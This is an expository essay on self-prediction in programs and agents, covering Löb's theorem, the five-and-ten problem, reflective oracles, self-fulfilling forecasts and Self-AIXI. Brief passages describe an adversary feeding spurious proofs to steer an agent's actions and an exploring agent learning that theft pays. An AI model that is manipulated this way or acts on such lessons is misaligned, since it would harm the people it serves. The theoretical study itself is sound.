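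In his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith took a different approach with his programming language 3-Lisp. An interpreter is itself a program, so something has to run it too. In 3-Lisp, every interpreter is a 3-Lisp program run by another interpreter above it, without end. A program can contain special procedures that run one level up, alongside its interpreter. These procedures receive, as data, the expression the interpreter was working on, the current values of the variables and a record of what remains to be done. A program can use them to examine its own computation while it runs, for example to find out how an error arose.

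A computer that had to run the endless tower would never complete a single step. But above the highest level that a program uses, every interpreter does the same routine work. The computer can therefore replace all of those levels with one built-in interpreter, and create a further level only when the program moves up to it. A program needs no extra levels if it never examines itself, and two if it also examines its own self-examination. Smith's design gives a program access to its running state as well as its text, though only to the state of the level below. The procedure that examines this state does not examine itself, much as Ryle's commentary does not cover itself. Another procedure, one level further up, can examine it.

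A machine can also predict itself approximately. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a self-modelling framework for AI systems that have limited resources and are part of the world they act in, partly so that a system can judge whether more computing resources would benefit it. An approximate model can base this judgment on the system's past. If each doubling of memory has so far cut the time for a task by about a third, the system can quickly estimate the effect of the next doubling, though the estimate may be wrong. Exact simulation would be a poor method here because a small machine would have to simulate a larger and faster one. Hibbard also wants the framework to help systems avoid being predicted by other agents, because an outside predictor may well have a faster computer.

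Some shortcuts give exact predictions. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes at least a million steps, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the result, 500,000,500,000, in a few steps. If the program can detect that its own loop computes this sum, it can use the formula to predict its output long before the loop would finish. It then has no reason to run the loop. Prediction by shortcut is most useful when the predicted run does something besides produce a number, such as moving a robot's arm.

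A system needs extra time to predict its own behaviour, but it does not need to be more complex. Eubanks (2008) argues in *Survival Strategies* that to survive indefinitely, an intelligent system must predict its own behaviour as well as its surroundings, and that it would have to be more complex than itself to do so. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. The argument fails by this measure, because the system's own program, together with a record of what happens around it, already produces all of its behaviour.

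In Eubanks's example, a system has a rule never to destroy itself, but it can rewrite its rules, including this one. To be sure that it will never drop the rule, it would have to follow every change it might make, every further change that might result, and so on. Eubanks rightly connects this to the halting problem, since no general method can determine whether an arbitrary self-modifying system will end up destroying itself. But he also quotes Byron Cook, a computer scientist whose team was trying to build a tool that could prove termination for 99.9 per cent of the programs people write. A self-modifying system could use a similar tool on itself and make only the changes that the tool can prove safe. It would have to reject some harmless changes because the tool couldn't prove them safe.

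## Agents that reason about a choice they have not yet made

A machine that has its own program can use it to choose as well as to predict. In one simple design, the agent tries to prove what follows from each of its possible actions and takes the action with the best result. This works for someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can treat it as a function that turns button presses into outcomes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this player with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's action is a fact about that world, and if the agent knows its own code, it may be able to work out in advance what it will do. It then has to work out what would happen if it did something that it can prove it won't do. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that this reasoning can go badly wrong.

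### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. For a given system strong enough for arithmetic, □P means "the system can prove P". P → Q is the material conditional, which is false only if P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

One might expect a trustworthy system to prove □P → P for every P, since this means only that P is true if the system can prove it. Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system can't do this. If a system can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove P. In symbols,

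□(□P → P) → □P.

For example, let P be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P means that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, or equivalently, that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a sentence S that means "if the system can prove S, then P". Such a sentence can refer to itself in much the same way as a quine. Suppose the system can prove □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

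1. Suppose that S is provable. Since S means □S → P, that conditional is provable too.
2. The system can check a proof of S, so □S is also provable.
3. P follows from □S → P and □S, so P is provable.
4. By the assumption □P → P, P is true.
5. These steps derive P from the supposition that S is provable, so they prove □S → P. But this is S, so the system has now proved S.
6. The system can check this proof too, so it proves □S. From □S and □S → P, it proves P.

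*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same reasoning makes standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent if the agents they describe can form sentences like S. Let □P mean that an agent knows P. An agent can know only what is true, so logics of knowledge include □P → P for every P, and by Löb's theorem the agent knows everything, including 0 = 1. Logics of belief become inconsistent if they assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements.

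### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all that matters. Demski and Garrabrant write both the agent and its universe as short programs, each of which can refer to the other's text. The universe pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent works like this:

1. For a long but limited time, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is *x*, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
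2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes 10.

One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take 10. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes 5. The reason is this statement, P:

*If the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0.*

The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable and the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5.
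2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is a conditional whose "if" part is false. It is therefore true as well.
4. So P is true if it is provable. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

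Löb's theorem is used only at step 5. The earlier steps seem to leave two possibilities, either that a proof of P exists and the agent takes 5, or that no proof exists and the agent takes 10. The theorem rules out the second. □P allows proofs of any length, while the agent can find only those within its limit, but a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers this case.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake and P is true. From the universe's program, the system can also prove that if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10. This is consistent with P, and the two conditionals together imply that the agent will not take 10, which is correct. The fault is in the agent's rule for choosing, which treats P as showing what would happen if the agent took 10. A material conditional with a false "if" part contains no information about that.

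The proof is possible only because the agent has correct knowledge of itself. If the system had the universe's program but not the agent's, it could still prove that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 10, but it could not prove P. P and the payoff rule together imply that the agent will not take 10, and nothing in the universe's program rules out taking 10. Experience would not correct the agent, because it takes 5, receives 5 as P predicts, and never finds out what the other bill would have paid.

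If the agent acts on the first proof it finds about the payoffs, searching for short proofs first helps in this example. The direct proof that taking 10 yields 10 is very short, so the agent finds it first and takes 10. But in a universe that behaves the same way and is harder to predict, the direct proof is longer, while the spurious proof is hardly any longer, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

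*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent may not have to find the spurious proof itself, because an adversary could present one to it. The paper suggests that an adversary could use such proofs to make an agent that obeys proofs about its own behaviour take any action. This claim is too strong for any single agent, since a consistent system cannot prove that the same agent will take two different actions in the same choice.

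### Acting against a proof about oneself

One repair, known as the chicken rule, turns the agent into a kind of contrary machine. Before it considers payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

If the system proved that the agent will not take 10, the agent would take 10. The system can follow the agent's program step by step, so it would also prove that the agent takes 10, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof for the agent to find. The agent can't find a proof of P either, because a few more steps would turn it into a proof that the agent will not take 10. (The agent must search slightly further for proofs about its actions than for proofs about payoffs, to cover these extra steps.) The agent finds no reason to take 5, so it takes 10.

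In return, the agent gives up some self-knowledge. It has its complete code, but it cannot prove, within its search limit, which bill it will take. The rule is also dangerous if the system has a false axiom, because the agent might prove that it will not drive off a cliff, and the rule would then make it do so.

The chicken rule does not prevent every misleading conditional. Suppose taking 5 pays 5, while taking 10 pays 10 if the agent's system is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Apart from the chicken rule, the agent takes 10 only if it proves that doing so pays more than 5. If it takes 10 because of the chicken rule, its system is inconsistent. If it takes 10 because it has proved that this pays 10, its system can prove that the agent takes 10 and receives 10, and therefore that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own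 consistency. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system proves that if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes 5, even if its system is consistent and taking 10 would have paid 10.

### Random exploration

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs face a similar problem. Such an agent might judge an action A by how probable each result B is, given A:

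Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(A).

If the agent is certain that it will not take A, this is 0/0 and has no value.

No real machine can be certain that its hardware will work, so the probability of A may never be zero. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that this small uncertainty is often not enough. They imagine an agent that takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly too. The probabilities are well defined, but they describe what happens when a damaged agent goes right, so a working agent that goes left because of them has made a mistake.

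Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with some small probability ε. Suppose an agent prefers the five-dollar bill but takes the ten-dollar bill in 1 per cent of choices. Its average payoff is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10, or 5.05 dollars. If the ten-dollar bill paid nothing, as in P, the average would be 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0, or 4.95 dollars. The agent's behaviour no longer makes the prediction true, and over many similar choices the agent can learn what the ten-dollar bill pays. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls this method the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that don't rely on proofs.

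The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and not apply what it learned to its ordinary choices. Designers can prevent such predictions with a rule that makes the agent act differently whenever it is too sure of its action.

An agent that prefers the ten-dollar bill but explores by taking the other one in 1 per cent of choices loses five cents per choice on average. This loss is small, but some actions are too harmful to try even once. An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploring, because an unpredictable action may have different results from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. If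 it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and would not hire it.

### What the agent's code leaves open

Another repair replaces the material conditional. In *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the agent reasons about edited copies of itself. Each copy is identical to the agent except that it immediately takes a particular action when it reaches the decision. The agent tries to prove which copy does best and then takes the same action. Each copy receives the amount it takes, either 5 or 10 dollars. Since each copy does take its action, no conditional is true merely because its "if" part is false.

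The difficulty is knowing what to edit. Suppose two robots run the same code, and each must either cooperate or betray the other. Each robot gains by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Editing only one robot's code makes betrayal look best, but it involves cases in which identical programs in the same situation act differently. Editing both makes cooperation look best. The robots' actual code is the same whichever edit one considers, so one can't tell from the code which edit is right. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

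A complete description of the agent and its universe determines the agent's action and its result. It does not describe what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, because the same code in the same situation cannot do anything else. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) don't cover logically impossible suppositions like this one.

The question looks easy to an outsider who has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, because the outsider can then put a different agent into the same universe and compare the payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant consider making this division most of the work of answering the question, and an agent that has only the text of the whole universe would still have to do it.

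### Predicting a choice while making it

Philosophers disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to their options while they are still deciding what to do. Isaac Levi, who thinks they can't, says that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that people cannot assign probability 0 or 1 to an option they are choosing among, and the strong thesis is that they cannot assign it any probability. Under both, other people can still predict the choice, and Levi accepts that people can also predict their own later choices.

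Wolfgang Spohn defends a form of the strong thesis. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, he criticises theories that assign probabilities to acts. His simplest argument is that these probabilities have no use. To decide, an agent needs to know what each act is likely to lead to and how much it would like the results. It then chooses the act it likes best, however probable that choice was.

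Spohn also has an argument about betting. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the bets they would accept. If someone would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, their probability for rain is 0.7. Rabinowicz gives an example of why this fails for one's own acts. Suppose a person prefers act B to act A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4 dollars. They should be willing to pay 10 dollars for a bet that pays 15 if they do A, because they can then do A and gain 5. But they shouldn't pay 4 dollars for a bet that pays 6 if they do A, because the gain is only 2. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so a single probability for A should make both bets equally fair.

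Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that such probabilities would leave principles of rational choice with no options to rule out. Suppose someone prefers *a* to *b* and can bet on choosing *a*. They can guarantee a win by choosing *a*, so they should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If betting rates are probabilities, their probability for *a* is 1, and they are certain that they will choose it. The weak thesis then implies that *b* is no longer an option. The same holds for every inferior option, so a principle of rational choice could never rule anything out. Levi claims only that these probabilities would be useless in deliberation, not that assigning them is contradictory.

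Rabinowicz objects that being willing to choose *a* and bet on it does not imply being willing to take the bet on its own. He gives the example of a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is prepared to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Levi replies that such doubt is ruled out because, by assumption, the person can choose the combination.

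Even if Levi is right about this, his conclusion depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. A bet on one's own act provides a reason to perform the act, and so changes the probability that the bet should measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet's effect does not show that he had no probability for falling asleep before anyone mentioned it. Rabinowicz also concludes that the betting arguments undermine the link between probabilities and bets, not the probabilities themselves.

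Hájek also questions Levi's other steps. Someone can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and can deliberate to find out. Someone who is certain that they will order red wine is still able to order white.

Another argument for the strong thesis is that deliberating agents have no evidence about what they will choose. Joyce (2007) replies in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that they can create this evidence. An agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to her are closely tied to the causes of those acts, so her evidence about what she is about to do can outweigh earlier correlations. Joyce thinks she is in this sense free to believe what she wants about her own actions. Hájek adds that she has more evidence than observers do if she notices a slight inclination towards the red wine that they cannot detect.

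The strong thesis also affects probabilities for other events. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, believing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her being worried either. The same problem arises when the connection is looser. If he thought her worry 90 per cent likely if he went to Iraq, 10 per cent likely if he went to Italy and 30 per cent likely overall, those figures would imply a 25 per cent probability of his going to Iraq.

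Rabinowicz answers Spohn's argument about usefulness by suggesting a use for the probabilities people assign to their own options. A person might spend little time on an unattractive option because they are unlikely to choose it. The probabilities can also explain indecision. In a well-known puzzle, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has very probably predicted where he will be. The more he inclines towards Aleppo, the more likely it becomes that Death is waiting there, so Damascus looks better. As he then inclines towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better again. Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, which Hájek discusses, treats deciding as a process of this kind, in which people repeatedly revise the probabilities of their options.

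Spohn and Levi still have a good case for leaving the probabilities of a person's own choices out of the calculation of how good an option's results are likely to be. That calculation requires the probabilities of the results given the option, but not the probability of choosing it. Rabinowicz accepts that a suitably weakened decision theory could manage without probabilities for choices, but this does not show that people have no such probabilities while deliberating.

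Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is essentially terminological. If probabilities are by definition guides to betting, the thesis is much easier to defend than if they can be any degree of confidence. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts some of his criticisms but argues that he misses the most plausible version of the thesis and a deeper puzzle that every agent faces.

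In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the weaker claim that a free agent's choice may not always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent does not decide at random. Gijsbers's beeping device also falsifies any prediction it receives, so such a limit does not require free will.

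## Predictions that stay correct after they are taken into account

Gijsbers's device swaps "beep" and "silence", so no prediction it receives can come true. Forecasts of quantities are different, because people's reactions often change gradually as the forecast number changes. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a public forecast can change people's behaviour and still be correct. Herbert Simon proved the same for election polls that year.

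### Forecasting an election in public

Suppose a candidate would get 70 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. When a forecast appears, some of her supporters decide that she doesn't need their votes, and her share becomes 0.7 − 0.4*P*, where *P* is the published share. If a pollster publishes 0.7, she gets 0.42. If the pollster foresees this and publishes 0.42, she gets 0.532, and publishing 0.532 would give her 0.487. Each adjusted forecast turns out wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress had led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

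But the pollster can solve *P* = 0.7 − 0.4*P* to find a forecast that needs no adjustment. The solution is 0.5, so if the pollster publishes 0.5, the candidate gets 0.5. This forecast is a fixed point of the voters' reaction, a value that the reaction returns unchanged.

In this example, repeated corrections also approach 0.5, because each error is 0.4 times the size of the one before. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that the forecaster reaches a correct forecast at the end of such a series. Grunberg and Modigliani considered this reading a tempting mistake. A correct forecast can exist even where corrections lead away from it. If the voters react more strongly, so that the candidate's share is 1.1 − 1.2*P* for forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9, a forecast of 0.5 is still correct. But publishing 0.6 gives a share of 0.38, publishing 0.38 gives 0.644, and publishing 0.644 gives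 0.327, so the errors grow.

Let *R*(*P*) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes *P*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that a correct public forecast exists if *R* is bounded and also continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the forecast is of a share of the vote. *R*(0) cannot be less than 0 and *R*(1) cannot be more than 1, so as *P* rises from 0 to 1, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the outcome never jumps, it must equal the forecast for at least one value of *P*. The 1954 papers use a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this reasoning to forecasts of several quantities at once.

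Votes come in whole numbers, so a real electorate's reaction has small jumps, but they hardly matter in a large election. If the outcome is the continuous formula's result rounded to the nearest vote, the forecast is off by at most half a vote.

A more practical objection is that the forecaster has to find the fixed point, which, according to Palacio-Vera, requires knowing the public's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If only half of the complacent supporters believe it, the candidate's share is 0.7 − 0.2*P*. The correct forecast is then about 0.583, and publishing 0.5 gives her a share of 0.6.

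In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. If enough people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because the forecast brings about what it predicts.

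Continuity can also fail in less obvious ways. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast for markets under uncertainty may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

### Why a probability can succeed where yes or no fails

Suppose the candidate gets 0.6 of the vote if the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.4 otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, because a forecast below 0.5 leads to a result above 0.5, and any other forecast leads to a result below 0.5. A yes-or-no prediction also fails if people do the opposite of what it predicts, since there is no intermediate answer to give.

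A forecaster who states a probability has more options. If the candidate's chance of winning falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the stated probability of a win rises from 0 to 1, some stated probability is correct. Without this smoothness, there may not be a correct probability to state. For example, suppose a device beeps if the stated probability of a beep is below one half and stays silent otherwise. Any stated probability below one half is wrong because the device is then certain to beep, and any other is wrong because the device is then certain to stay silent.

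The jump disappears if the device receives only the word "beep" or "silence" and the predictor chooses the word at random. If the predictor chooses "beep" with probability *q*, Gijsbers's device beeps with probability 1 − *q*, which changes smoothly with *q*. At *q* = 1/2, the device beeps half the time, as often as the predictor chooses "beep".

### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind, including questions that no program can answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. These machines can also flip coins, so their output may depend on chance. Each question gives a machine M and a threshold *p*, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. For machines that are certain to stop with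 an output of 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Suppose a contrary machine queries the oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes, and 1 if the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

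1. If *q* is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then answer yes for certain, which makes *q* equal to 1, a contradiction.
2. If *q* is greater than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2. The oracle must then answer no for certain, which makes *q* equal to 0, another contradiction.
3. If *q* is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither condition applies.

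Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question as if by tossing a fair coin. The machine still does the opposite of the answer it gets, so the oracle doesn't predict the individual output, but it does give correct information about the probability. An observer who asks about the same machine with a threshold of 0.49 gets yes, and with a threshold of 0.51 gets no. The observer can't find out which answer the machine will get, because the oracle makes a separate random choice for each query.

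Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet both conditions for all such questions, however the machines refer to one another. They also give a more elementary proof for finite sets of questions, where the machines can query the oracle only about questions in the set, and only a limited number of times. This proof turns the questions into a game with one main player per question. The probability that a player chooses "yes" becomes the oracle's probability of answering yes. Choosing "no" gives a payoff of *p*, while choosing "yes" gives an average payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. A player maximizing its average payoff chooses "yes" if that probability is greater than *p*, "no" if it is less, and has no preference if the two are equal. Extra players copy the main players' probabilities, to allow for machines that query the oracle several times.

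John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium of this game gives the oracle's answers, so any method for computing equilibria will find those answers.

### Agents that model one another

Two agents can use a reflective oracle to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code. If both predicted correctly, both would win, which is impossible. If each tried to predict by simulating the other, neither simulation would ever finish.

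Fallenstein and colleagues design agents that consult an oracle instead of simulating each other. Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program that gives the result of each action and includes other agents as ordinary parts of the world. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the average values of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 0 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. Agents that choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, so in Matching Pennies each shows heads half the time.

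The agent's designer supplies the program that gives the result of each action. Reflective oracles therefore don't solve the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent has to work out those results from a description that includes its own code.

These agents also know the game and the other players' programs. An agent that has to learn them can start with a list of hypotheses, give each a probability and revise the probabilities as it observes more. If the correct hypothesis has a probability above zero, the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" and its predictions converge on the truth. But the other agents may be learning in the same way. Working out the best response to a list of hypotheses usually takes more computing power than running any hypothesis on the list, so agents that learn this way tend not to appear on their own lists. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large list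 that does include them.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each has a list of strategies its opponent might use. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a particular round, or until the other agent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to these beliefs is always on the list. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, the best response is no longer on it.

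Their solution is a list of all the machines that can consult a given reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. A machine on the list can also use the oracle to find the best response to the whole list, so the list includes the agents that learn from it. Some machines on the list may run forever without an output, and for these more than one answer from the oracle can be allowed. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, the oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for those above 0.5, but it can give any answer in between. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem in general.

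A grain of truth leads to good predictions but not always to good decisions. Suppose two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and wins when the coins match. The second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. The second agent could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it began with a strong belief that departing from its habit would lead to zero reward forever. It therefore never tries anything else and never learns that the belief is false.

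Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agents explore enough that each one's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a best response to the others.

### Prices on sentences

Reflective oracles are not computable, but a computer could in principle carry out logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Every day the market sets new prices, while a separate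 program keeps proving theorems.

The traders are programs that take the prices as input and decide how many shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It exploits the market if, across all outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. For example, suppose the market kept pricing sentences of some easily recognised type at 50 cents, although they all turned out to be provable. A trader could buy a share in each and gain 50 cents every time. The prices of such sentences must therefore approach one dollar, even if the proofs come much later.

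Garrabrant and colleagues require the amount each trader buys or sells to vary continuously with prices. They combine many traders into one and use Brouwer's theorem to show that, on any day, some set of prices leaves this combined trader unable to profit from that day's trades. The program searches for prices close enough to these.

The market is itself a program, so mathematical sentences can describe its prices, which represent its beliefs. One theorem shows that the market prices such sentences more accurately as the days pass. For example, the sentence "today's price of sentence A is between 40 and 60 cents" gets a price close to one dollar if the price of A is clearly inside this range, and close to zero if it is clearly outside. Its price can be in between only when the price of A is very near 40 or 60 cents, and this margin of uncertainty shrinks towards zero over time.

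Another theorem covers sentences about their own price. For each day *n*, there is a sentence that means "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents". If its price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a buyer gains 30 cents. If its price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a seller keeps the 90 cents. Traders could exploit a market that kept making either mistake, so the price on day *n* approaches 80 cents as *n* grows.

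Each of these sentences is either true or false, and anyone who calculates the day's price exactly can tell which. But the market assigns a probability of about 80 per cent to its price being below 80 cents, because that is what the sentence means. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about self-knowledge, since the price is at the edge of the range. A reflective oracle answers the contrary machine at random, while a logical inductor is deterministic and is uncertain only because it can't determine its own price precisely enough when setting it.

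### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also model its own future behaviour, but AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does not. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the environment. Its planning also makes it uncomputable, so the environments it considers include none that contain another AIXI.

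Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), it has two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one, its self-model, about which policy it is running. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. That action may be better than the one the self-model predicted, but the self-model also learns from the agent's past actions and can come to predict these improvements.

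The self-model can learn the agent's real policy only if that policy is among its hypotheses. Catt and colleagues assumed that it is, but did not prove this for a particular set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) report in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that reflective oracles make a suitable set easy to find, and Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result.

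Self-AIXI still keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, which treats its actions and observations as a single sequence produced by an unknown program. Because joint AIXI plans, its own behavior again falls outside the hypotheses it considers, so its predictions are not guaranteed to be accurate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that its prediction method can fail even in an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent, if an adversary chooses the actions. It is an open question whether the agent's own choices would ever cause such a failure.

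The framework of Meulemans and colleagues also uses a single model, in which each hypothesis is a whole universe containing the agent. The agent predicts both its actions and its observations using a "reflective universal inductor", which averages over many possible universes. Machines in those universes can consult an oracle about the inductor's own probabilities. The oracle's answers depend on the average, the average depends on the machines, and the machines depend on the oracle. The paper proves that these circular dependencies have a consistent solution.

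The agent's hypotheses then include its own universe, provided that it consults the oracle only a limited number of times for each action. This limit rules out unlimited planning, but the agent can look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. The paper also gives a version with ordinary reflective oracles, which allows unlimited planning and lets different agents start from different probabilities. However, an ordinary reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs to machines that run forever, while the new inductor leaves these machines out.

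An agent that uses a single model for itself and the world can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. To calculate the consequences of each action, the agent must give every possible history a probability above zero, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant's objection still partly applies, because the prediction for an unlikely action may come mainly from universes in which the agent behaves randomly.

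Even an accurate self-model can prevent an agent from improving. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches the best policy, even though its hypotheses include the universe it is in. The result also applies to Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead, and it refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues.

In a simpler example, an agent gets a small reward for pressing button C and a large one for pressing A and then B. If its self-model predicts that it would press C after A, pressing A looks pointless, so it always presses C. Its predictions about what it actually does are correct, and it never observes what it would do after A. Planning more steps ahead solves the problem here, because the agent can consider A and B together.

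### How hard it is to find a fixed point

A single continuous forecast that stays correct after publication is easy to find. The pollster can use a model of the voters to predict the outcome if the middle of the range were published. If the predicted outcome is higher than that forecast, a correct forecast lies in the upper half of the range, and if it is lower, one lies in the lower half. Ten such steps narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, and the pollster doesn't have to publish any of the trial forecasts.

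Forecasting many quantities that affect one another is much harder. Trying every combination of values for 20 quantities, each to two decimal places, would take about 10^40 trials. No known method finds Nash equilibria quickly in every game. Logical induction is computable, but its search through possible prices is far too slow for practical use.

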